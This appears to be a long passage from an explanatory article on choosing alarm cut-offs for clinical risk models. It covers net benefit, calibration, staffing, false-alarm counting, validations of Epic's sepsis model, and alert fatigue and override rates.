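Britsch and colleagues found the alarm rate unacceptably high at the 2.1% cut-off and the sensitivity too low at 20.0%, so they used both cut-offs to divide patients into three risk groups. By their counts, lowering the cut-off from 20.0% to 2.1% adds about 590 true alarms and 6,800 false ones, or nearly 12 false alarms for each extra death the model predicts. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what staff would do for those patients, which neither index takes into account.

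A default cut-off can be a poor choice. Software often uses 50%, which is right only if a needless intervention does as much harm as a needed one does good. In *Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification* (2026), a model predicting death within a year of hip fracture surgery had a sensitivity of 12.8% at that cut-off. Using Youden's index to choose the cut-off lowered it to 34% and raised the sensitivity to 51.7%.

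*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a deterioration model whose settings listed a cut-off of 0.72 as the one that maximised F1. Only 621 of 160,748 scores reached it, and the alarm caught 4.3% of the periods that came before a deterioration. When the developers recalculated the cut-off, they got 0.153. They could have spotted the mistake using the result from Lipton and colleagues that, for a calibrated score, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, that cut-off cannot exceed 0.5.

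### When the model's probabilities are wrong

The threshold H ÷ (H + B) is a true probability, so a hospital can use it as a cut-off only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities. Hoessly explains that a model that overestimates risk sets off alarms for patients whose real risk is below the threshold. If there are enough of these alarms, the PPV falls below the threshold and the hospital would be better off with no alarm. This is more likely when the threshold is above the base rate, as it is on the example ward. Hoessly also explains that a model that underestimates risk misses patients who need a response, and using it can be worse than responding to everyone, mostly when the threshold is below the base rate.

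The harm this does depends on how far the affected patients' risks are from the threshold. Suppose again that half of the ward's 135 alerted patients have a risk of 11% and half a risk of 49%. If a fault halves every probability, the patients at 11% no longer trigger alarms, and about seven deteriorations go unflagged. Net benefit still stays at about 0.029, because responding to a patient at 11% is barely worthwhile when the threshold is 10%. If the fault instead divides every probability by five, even the patients at 49% get a score of only 9.8%, so no alarms go off and net benefit falls to zero.

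ADNEX is an example of a model that remained useful despite a moderate error. Van Calster and colleagues checked it on 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer, 23% more than the model predicted. Using the model still had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%. However, when they counted a missed cancer as nine times as bad as needless surgery, which implies a threshold of 10%, the cut-off that did least harm in these women was 6%. A surgeon who correctly worked out the 10% threshold would therefore have had the wrong cut-off for this model until someone recalibrated it.

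### What the staff can handle

A hospital may not have enough staff to respond to every patient above the cut-off, so the Toronto team's table of possible cut-offs also shows clinicians the number needed to alert (NNA). This is the number of alerts staff must answer to find one true alert, or 1 ÷ PPV. It is 3.4 on the example ward.

The two cut-offs in the hypothetical Toronto example give about 7 and 49 alerts a month. Yan and colleagues explain how a hospital might choose between them if the model predicts death and suggests a palliative care consultation. A hospital with few palliative care specialists could choose the higher cut-off, which has an NNA of about 2. A hospital could accept the lower one if the patient's own team first checks who needs a consultation, which moves work from the specialists to the ward.

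Some teams base the cut-off on how many alerts staff can handle. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that clinicians agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores each patient six times a day, which gives 120 scores. If 5% of them set off an alert and the PPV is 20%, staff get six alerts a day, of which about five are useless. If staff will accept only two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be useful, no more than 1.7% of scores can set off an alert and the PPV must be at least 33%. A model that cannot meet both conditions is not worth installing in that unit, even if its AUROC is high.

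*Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (2026) describes a model that flags emergency department patients with opioid addiction who might join a treatment trial. Staff have to review each flagged patient while the patient is still there. When choosing the cut-off, the team considered the expected number of alerts per shift and accepted lower sensitivity for a higher PPV. Simple rules, such as whether the patient received an overdose antidote before arrival, are meant to catch patients the model misses.

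The average number of alerts per true alert can understate how many false alarms come with each additional event caught. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* examined a points score for frail older patients on a 24-bed ward. Adding a rule that any single very abnormal vital sign also sets off an alarm would catch about one more event every ten days, but it would produce 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. By the threshold formula, the extra rule makes sense only if the benefit of one true alarm outweighs the harm of 13 false ones.

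In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers adapt net benefit to limited resources and call the amount a hospital can achieve the realized net benefit. Suppose the response team on the example ward has time for only half of the 135 alerted patients and sees them in the order their alarms go off. It reaches about 20 of the 40 who will deteriorate, and net benefit halves to about 0.015. If the hospital instead raises the cut-off so that only the patients at 49% risk set off alarms, the team reaches about 33, and net benefit stays close to 0.029.

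So a shortage of staff can justify a higher cut-off. Wynants and colleagues make a similar point about waiting lists, where a false positive does more harm if it delays treatment for someone who needs it. This raises H and therefore the threshold. But a hospital that raises the cut-off for this reason should also record the lower threshold. Otherwise, patients whose risk falls between the two will seem not to need a response, when nobody was available to give one.

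### Round numbers

Many cut-offs in medicine are round numbers that are easy to remember, not values based on a calculation or a workload. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for signs that these numbers affect who survives. They used a type of model that draws a separate curve of the risk of death for each measurement, adjusted for the others. If risk increases steadily with a measurement, its curve should rise smoothly. A sudden jump or fall at a round number suggests that doctors begin treatment there.

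In models of pneumonia patients from the 1980s, the risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. In models of intensive care records from one American hospital, patients with a blood sodium above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. The risk began to fall at 150, where doctors also gave more water and electrolytes. For creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, the risk peaked near 3.5 mg/dL, a cut-off in two widely used severity scores, and fell at higher levels, where more patients received continuous dialysis.

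Lengerich and colleagues infer that some patients just below these numbers would have benefited from the treatment given to patients above them. The evidence is indirect, because nobody assigned treatment at random. For example, people on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, which might explain part of the creatinine pattern. Changes over time give the inference some support. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the decades as practice changed, although one at 80 remained.

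These cut-offs apply to single measurements, but they can also distort risk scores. A model trained on the sodium data would give a severe excess a lower risk score than a moderate one, because the data reflect the effects of treatment. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat could then withhold care from the patients who most need it.

### One cut-off for everyone

Round numbers persist partly because they help staff act consistently, which is also the main argument for a single cut-off. With one cut-off, two nurses on different shifts will call the doctor for the same patient. A cut-off also helps staff decide quickly. Wynants and colleagues generally prefer probabilities to risk groups, but they accept that groups tied to a recommended action are useful in emergency triage, where there is little time to deliberate. A fixed cut-off also makes it easier to hold a hospital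 to account, because after a death anyone can check whether the patient's score crossed it and whether staff responded.

One argument against a single cut-off is that H and B differ between patients. Vickers and colleagues compare a man with school-age children, who wants to find any lethal cancer while it is curable, with an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. Both may be reasonable, but they have different thresholds for a biopsy. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such preferences in the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by how bad the patient considers it. Someone who thinks the heart drug's side effect is twice as bad as a heart attack should take the drug only if their risk is at least 20%, instead of 10%. Treatment risks also vary between patients. For example, a drug that causes bleeding is more dangerous for someone who already bleeds easily.

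Official cut-offs also vary, and their basis can be unclear. In 2013, American heart associations lowered the risk threshold at which they recommended preventive treatment, and another national body then set a higher one. Wynants and colleagues cite later analyses that put the threshold higher still. Guidelines on blood clots commonly classify a 30% risk of another clot within five years as high and a 3% risk as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how those numbers were calculated.

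Individual thresholds also have problems. Patients and doctors may find it hard to put numbers on the harms. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a high genetic risk of breast cancer who is considering having both breasts removed. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from those used in practice. And if each doctor chooses a threshold, similar patients may get different care because of their doctors' attitudes to risk rather than their own.

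Disagreement over the threshold matters more when more patients fall in the disputed range. Based on Wynants and colleagues' figures for ADNEX, about 22 of every 100 women had a predicted risk between 6% and 41%, close to the range of thresholds that clinicians proposed. The choice of threshold determines whether these 22 women have advanced surgery, and there is usually time to ask them what they want. Almost any of the proposed thresholds would lead to the same decision for the other 78.

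A ward alarm first brings a nurse to check on the patient. Few patients would object to that, so the hospital can set one cut-off for all patients, based on its staffing and how many deteriorations it is willing to miss. Patients' values matter more for later decisions that may follow, such as a move to intensive care.

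## How many alarms are false

A hospital that sets its cut-off by what staff can handle has to predict how many alarms will go off and how many of them will be false. On the example ward, where the base rate is 5%, about 30% of alarms are true. Suppose the hospital extends the alarm to a healthier ward with a base rate of 2%, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 90%. Among 1,000 patients there, the alarm goes off for 16 who deteriorate and 98 who do not, so only about 14% of alarms are true. Nurses answer 114 alarms instead of 135 but find 16 deteriorating patients instead of 40. To bring the share of true alarms back to 30%, the model would need a specificity of about 96%, which would reduce false alarms from 98 to 37.

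### Scoring every 15 minutes

The ward example counts each patient once, but a model that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, and any of them can set off a false alarm. If each score for a patient who stays well had an independent 1% chance of reaching the cut-off, 62% of these patients would set off at least one false alarm a day. Real scores are far from independent, because each one uses mostly the same measurements as the last, so false alarms cluster in fewer patients. Even so, Edelson and colleagues report that in the Yale hospitals, 6% of NEWS scores reached 5, the cut-off for moderate risk, but 32% of admissions had at least one score that high.

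Clustering also means that staff get the same false alarm repeatedly. A physician told MedCity News (2021) about a patient with a rapidly worsening lung disease who set off sepsis warnings two or three times a day because he was short of breath and had a fast pulse.

The share of alerts that are false depends on how a hospital handles these repeats and how researchers count them. Suppose a patient's score reaches the cut-off exactly 48 hours before a transfer to intensive care and stays above it. The table shows how many alerts this patient sets off under four policies, and how many of them count as true, depending on how soon after an alert the transfer has to happen.

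| Policy | Alerts | True if the transfer must follow within 4 hours | True if within 24 hours | True if at any time in the stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at every score | 192 | 16 | 96 | 192 |
| Alert, then 8 hours of silence | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| One alert per 12-hour shift | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| One alert per stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same scores can give this patient a positive predictive value anywhere from 0% to 100%. When an alert arrives, a nurse wants to know whether something is about to happen, and a count per score is closer to measuring that than a count per patient. But a count per score overstates the workload if the hospital silences repeat alerts.

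In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted false alerts both per patient and hour by hour for the same model and patients. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently during 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Counted per patient, the PPV was 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for each true one. For the hourly count, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked for sepsis in the next eight. The PPV fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

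Part of this gap comes from a bias in the count per patient. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, which ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so there was less time for a false alarm.

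Silencing repeat alerts reduces their number but can hide the ones that matter. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm earlier, which silenced the alert just before onset. This test may be too harsh, because a nurse who checked the patient after the earlier alert might still be watching them more closely.

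### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, set its cut-off at 6.

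In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' report against alert counts. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

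Wong, Cao and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct. The proportion that were correct (the PPV) may even have risen, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, but nurses still had more alerts to answer.

The model's accuracy had been poor before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

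At this base rate, a PPV of 12% means that staff learned very little from an alert, although the same PPV is not necessarily bad for a rarer event. Sepsis occurred in 12% of stays with an alert and in about 5% of those without one. On the example ward, the equivalent figures are 30% and just over 1%.

With one alert per patient, Michigan's staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had rechecked patients each time a score passed the cut-off, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

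Epic replied that the researchers had used a low cut-off. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company wrote that a higher cut-off, which produces fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher cut-off would probably have raised the PPV, but the model would have missed more cases than the two-thirds it already missed, and the AUROC would not have changed. The cut-off in the study, 6, was also the one Michigan actually used.

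Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, though the team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. Epic's definition may explain some of the gap between the results, but tests elsewhere also gave lower figures than Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies of the first version and got an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

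Epic's director of nursing informatics also told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the company's model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older checklist for signs of inflammation, and found about 10% more of those with sepsis. That is a useful improvement for a hospital already using SIRS, but it does not show how many of the model's alerts are false.

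### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that doctors from leading health systems had helped Epic decide that this was the best definition (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

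Independent tests show that the new version is better. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi reported an AUROC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the first in emergency patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems; 3.3% of the visits involved sepsis. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With cut-offs set to catch 60% of cases, the new version had a PPV of 13% to 26% per visit, about twice that of the old one.

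Most alerts were still false, and the figures were much worse when each score was counted separately. Only 2% to 4% of scores above the cut-off were followed by sepsis within four hours, so staff who checked every one would need 24 to 69 checks per case. Wong, Currey and colleagues also simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value (PPV) remained low.

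These results also show the limits of the base-rate calculation for the two wards. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth in Cleveland (1.8% of the visits analysed) as at Michigan (4.1%), yet the PPV was higher, at 20% compared with 13%, because specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and only 83% at Michigan. If specificity had been 83% at both, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 6%. Michigan's hospital treats more complex cases, and it is harder to pick out the patients who are developing sepsis when many others are also very ill. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the first version also did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common.

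A hospital therefore cannot work out its PPV from its own base rate and another hospital's sensitivity and specificity. It cannot copy the other hospital's cut-off either. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37.

The definition of the event also affects how many alarms count as false. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.89. Under the definition used for American hospital quality reports, 1.2% did, and the AUROC was 0.94. With cut-offs that balanced sensitivity and specificity, the PPV was 11% under Sepsis-3 and 7% under the quality-report definition. The model ranked patients better under the quality-report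 definition, but a larger share of its alarms were false because fewer patients met that definition.

Wong, Currey and colleagues report that in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### Six scores on the same patients

Because the setting affects the PPV so much, the fairest way to compare alarms is to test them on the same patients. Edelson and colleagues tested three commercial models (eCART, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index) and three points-based scores (NEWS, its update NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score, or MEWS) this way at seven Yale New Haven hospital sites. The AUROCs not given earlier were 0.831 for NEWS2, 0.828 for the Rothman Index and 0.757 for MEWS.

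To compare the number of alerts, the study started with a NEWS of 5, which caught about half of deteriorations when each score was counted separately. For each of the other models, it used the cut-off with the closest sensitivity. It then counted how many of the 362,926 admissions would have had at least one alert, and how many of the 16,693 deteriorations the alerts would have caught.

| Score | Admissions with an alert | Deteriorations caught | False alerts per true alert |
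|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 73,761 | 13,989 | 4.3 |
| Rothman Index | 76,287 | 11,805 | 5.5 |
| NEWS2 | 107,208 | 13,719 | 6.8 |
| NEWS | 115,301 | 14,055 | 7.2 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 121,471 | 13,685 | 7.9 |
| MEWS | 131,572 | 13,792 | 8.5 |

eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer admissions than NEWS but missed 66 more deteriorations, which works out to more than 600 false alerts avoided for each extra deterioration missed. Most hospitals would probably accept that trade-off. Epic's index would have flagged more admissions than NEWS and caught fewer deteriorations, so machine-learning models do not always reduce false alarms.

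The Rothman Index looks better in the table than when Edelson and colleagues counted each score separately, which gave it a PPV of 6.9%, compared with 9.5% for NEWS. Its alerts were concentrated in fewer patients, so it flagged fewer admissions but also caught only 71% of deteriorations, compared with 84% for NEWS.

Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, which makes eCART. The comparison may also have favoured eCART because Epic's index and the Rothman Index ran live, while the researchers calculated eCART from the records afterwards. If staff see a high live score and treat the patient in time to avoid a transfer to intensive care, the alert counts as false even though it worked. This could make a live score look worse than it is. However, the results were similar at sites with and without alerts to nurses' phones.

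### Late and redundant alerts

Some true alarms are of little use because they arrive too late or concern patients whom doctors are already treating. Suppose that on the example ward, 10 of the 40 true alarms go off minutes before the patient's transfer and another 10 go off after treatment has begun. The PPV is still 30%, but nurses have to read and answer 135 alarms to get 20 useful warnings (15%).

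At the high-risk cut-offs in the Yale comparison, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 hours for NEWS and 1 hour for Epic's index. But Edelson and colleagues counted each missed deterioration as zero hours of warning, and Epic's index missed 46% of them at its cut-off. Its median is therefore low mainly because it missed so many patients, and does not show that its alerts usually came late.

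Many of the true alerts in the 2021 Michigan study were redundant. Of the 843 sepsis patients whom the model caught, 660 received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The other 183 did not get timely treatment. They accounted for one in 38 of the stays that the model flagged.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the first version's apparent accuracy came from such alerts, using 77,582 stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) as the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

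| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last PPV is about the same as the base rate, so an alert at that stage gave staff almost no new information. Epic's definition of sepsis onset may help to explain this. According to Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the 2021 study, Epic set onset at the time a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

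The strictest count may exclude too many scores. In nearly half of the cases, the first sign was a lactate test, which a doctor can order without having decided to treat for sepsis, so an alert after the test might still speed up treatment. But when Kamran and colleagues excluded only scores that came after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was still just 0.55.

The second version of the model gives more useful warnings. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90, only slightly lower than without this restriction. In the cases the model detected, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order across the four health systems.

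Dutta and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy under Sepsis-3 when they excluded scores recorded after an order for cultures or antibiotics. This is weak evidence, however, because they had defined sepsis onset as the time of the culture or antibiotics, so the main analysis already left out most of those scores. In a harder test, they excluded scores after the first lactate order, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

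## Alert fatigue: what it is and how well it is measured

When most alerts are false, late or repeated, staff may stop responding to the useful ones too. This is called alert fatigue, and researchers have three main explanations for it.

One explanation for alert fatigue is overload, where clinicians get more messages than they have time to deal with. If so, they should respond less when they are busy or when several alerts arrive together, and more when the load lightens. A second is desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. Responses should then peak soon after a hospital introduces an alert and decline afterwards, even if the alert stays accurate. A third is rational discounting, where people learn how often an alert is right and respond in proportion.

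Two changes to the example ward show how overload and discounting differ. If each nurse has twice as many patients and the alarm's PPV stays at 30%, each nurse gets twice as many alarms. Overload, but not discounting, predicts that nurses will respond to a smaller share of them. If the number of alarms stays the same and the PPV falls to 15%, only discounting predicts a weaker response. The remedy for overload is fewer messages of any kind, while for discounting it is fewer false alarms, and for desensitisation it is retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

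### Reminders in primary care

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload and desensitisation as explanations for alert fatigue, using the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

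Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders, which is evidence against the simplest version of the overload explanation. However, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the acceptance rate, after adjustment for other differences between clinicians. Clinicians who got more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, while the others accepted 27%.

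About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats, meaning they had already appeared for the same patient in the same year. The acceptance rate was 10% lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in this share. Ancker and colleagues see these results as evidence of overload from complex work and uninformative alerts. But the results fit discounting equally well, because a repeat both adds to the number of messages and usually contains no new information. Low acceptance may also cause repeats, since a clinician who dismisses a reminder about an overdue test will probably see it again at the next visit.

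To test desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked how 46 clinicians responded to six reminders that the health centres introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season. This is weak evidence against desensitisation, because the study tested only six new reminders and the clinicians were already getting thousands of reminders a year before these were introduced.

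Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether doctors respond less to alerts over time. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* describes a 36-week study in which 178 doctors received alerts about patients who might suit a clinical trial. The doctors responded to about half of the alerts at first. The response rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks, though it was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Either desensitisation or doctors learning that few flagged patients qualified would explain this decline.

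Clinicians kept accepting a more selective alert for longer. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with slightly higher rates in between. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such drugs before but, by subtraction, about 96% when the patient had not. So in most overrides, the clinician had some reason to think the drug was safe. However, the yearly figures combine all clinicians, so acceptance by new staff could hide a decline among those who had seen the alert many times.

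### Responding in proportion to accuracy

The best-known evidence for discounting comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which they expected alarms to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none. Bliss (1993) reports on an experiment of the same design in a dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, and found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

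Probability matching shows that people notice how accurate an alarm is, but it is not a rational way to use that knowledge. On the example ward, where an alarm means a 30% risk and the threshold for responding is 10%, a nurse who knows nothing else about the patients should answer all 135 alarms. A nurse who matched the response rate to the 30% risk would answer about 40 alarms and reach only 12 of the 40 patients who will deteriorate.

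*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) found that people matched even when they had money at stake and there was no pattern to exploit. After reading a description of always choosing the likelier option, many of them agreed that it was the better strategy. Matching therefore seems to be an intuition that people can correct, which is a reason for hospitals to tell staff an alarm's PPV and explain why an alarm that is usually false can still deserve an answer every time.

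Nurses usually know something about their patients besides the alarm. A nurse who answers 30% of alarms may be choosing them at random or choosing the 30% that most need a response, and the response rate is the same either way.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

An alarm also affects what people do when it is silent. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call acting on an alarm "compliance" and holding back while it is silent "reliance". On the example ward, compliance should depend on the 30% risk among patients with an alarm, and reliance on the risk of just over 1% among patients without one. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they lower the risk among patients with an alarm, while misses should reduce only reliance, because they raise the risk among the other patients and give nurses a reason to go back to checking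 everyone themselves.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students had to track a moving target with a joystick and press a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm went off every time the gauge left its safe range, but also in 32 of the 40 trials when it didn't. The last group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 times the gauge left its safe range.

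As expected, students whose alarm missed failures trusted it when it sounded, but did worse at tracking because they kept checking the gauge. They responded to the alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds).

False alarms did more harm than the theory predicts. They slowed the response to true alarms to 1.69 seconds and made tracking worse even while the alarm was silent, when students could safely have ignored the gauge. Students who had false alarms were worse at detecting failures than students who had no alarm at all. One possible explanation is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss as quickly, so those who see many false alarms stop trusting the whole system.

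On a ward, misses are probably even harder to notice. A nurse who answers an alarm and finds a comfortable patient will probably remember it as false, but when a patient deteriorates without an alarm, nothing prompts staff to see this as an alarm failure, so they might trust a silent alarm more than they should. Stanford's alarm missed four-fifths of the events it was meant to predict. Raising a cut-off to reduce false alarms may keep staff responding to alarms, but it also adds misses that they have little chance to learn from.

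### Bedside monitors

Hospitals have long dealt with false alarms from bedside monitors, which sound when a measurement such as heart rate passes a limit. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of these alarms were false and intensive care nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. On the ordinary wards of a children's hospital in Philadelphia, 99% of monitor alarms required no action, according to The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015). *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports that in 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributor to serious alarm-related incidents.

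A later study filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action and that nurses took an average of 10.4 minutes to respond. If the nurses had matched their response rate to the share of alarms that needed action, they would have ignored more than 99% of the alarms.

But nurses did not treat all alarms alike, as Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) shows.

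| Situation | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two patients |
| Nurse with less than a year of experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more experience |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if they had not |
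| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

The number of useless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. This is evidence against a short-term effect of exposure, but an effect could still build up over months, which might help explain why experienced nurses were slower. The effect of having more patients is consistent with overload. The other differences suggest that nurses judged how likely each alarm was to matter and how soon someone else would notice a problem. An average response time of ten minutes may therefore partly reflect sensible triage rather than fatigue.

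Newer monitors have not removed the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable devices. The effects were mostly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. In some hospitals, staff switched alarms off because of earlier fatigue.

### What override rates measure

The usual measure of fatigue for alerts on a screen is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without following them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found override rates from 46% to 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. *Identifying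 false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

The main objection to this measure is that many overrides are appropriate. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken penicillin safely. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* describes 157,000 outpatient alerts in the Boston area. Clinicians overrode 52% of them, and 53% of those overrides were appropriate.

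Override rates can also be a poor guide to how many mistakes clinicians make. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care clinicians overrode 60% of drug interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 68% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the clinicians who overrode most. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports a 78% override rate for alerts about drugs and kidney function, but only 29% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. This override rate is less than a third higher than the rate for drug interaction alerts, but the share of sampled overrides that were inappropriate is more than twice as high.

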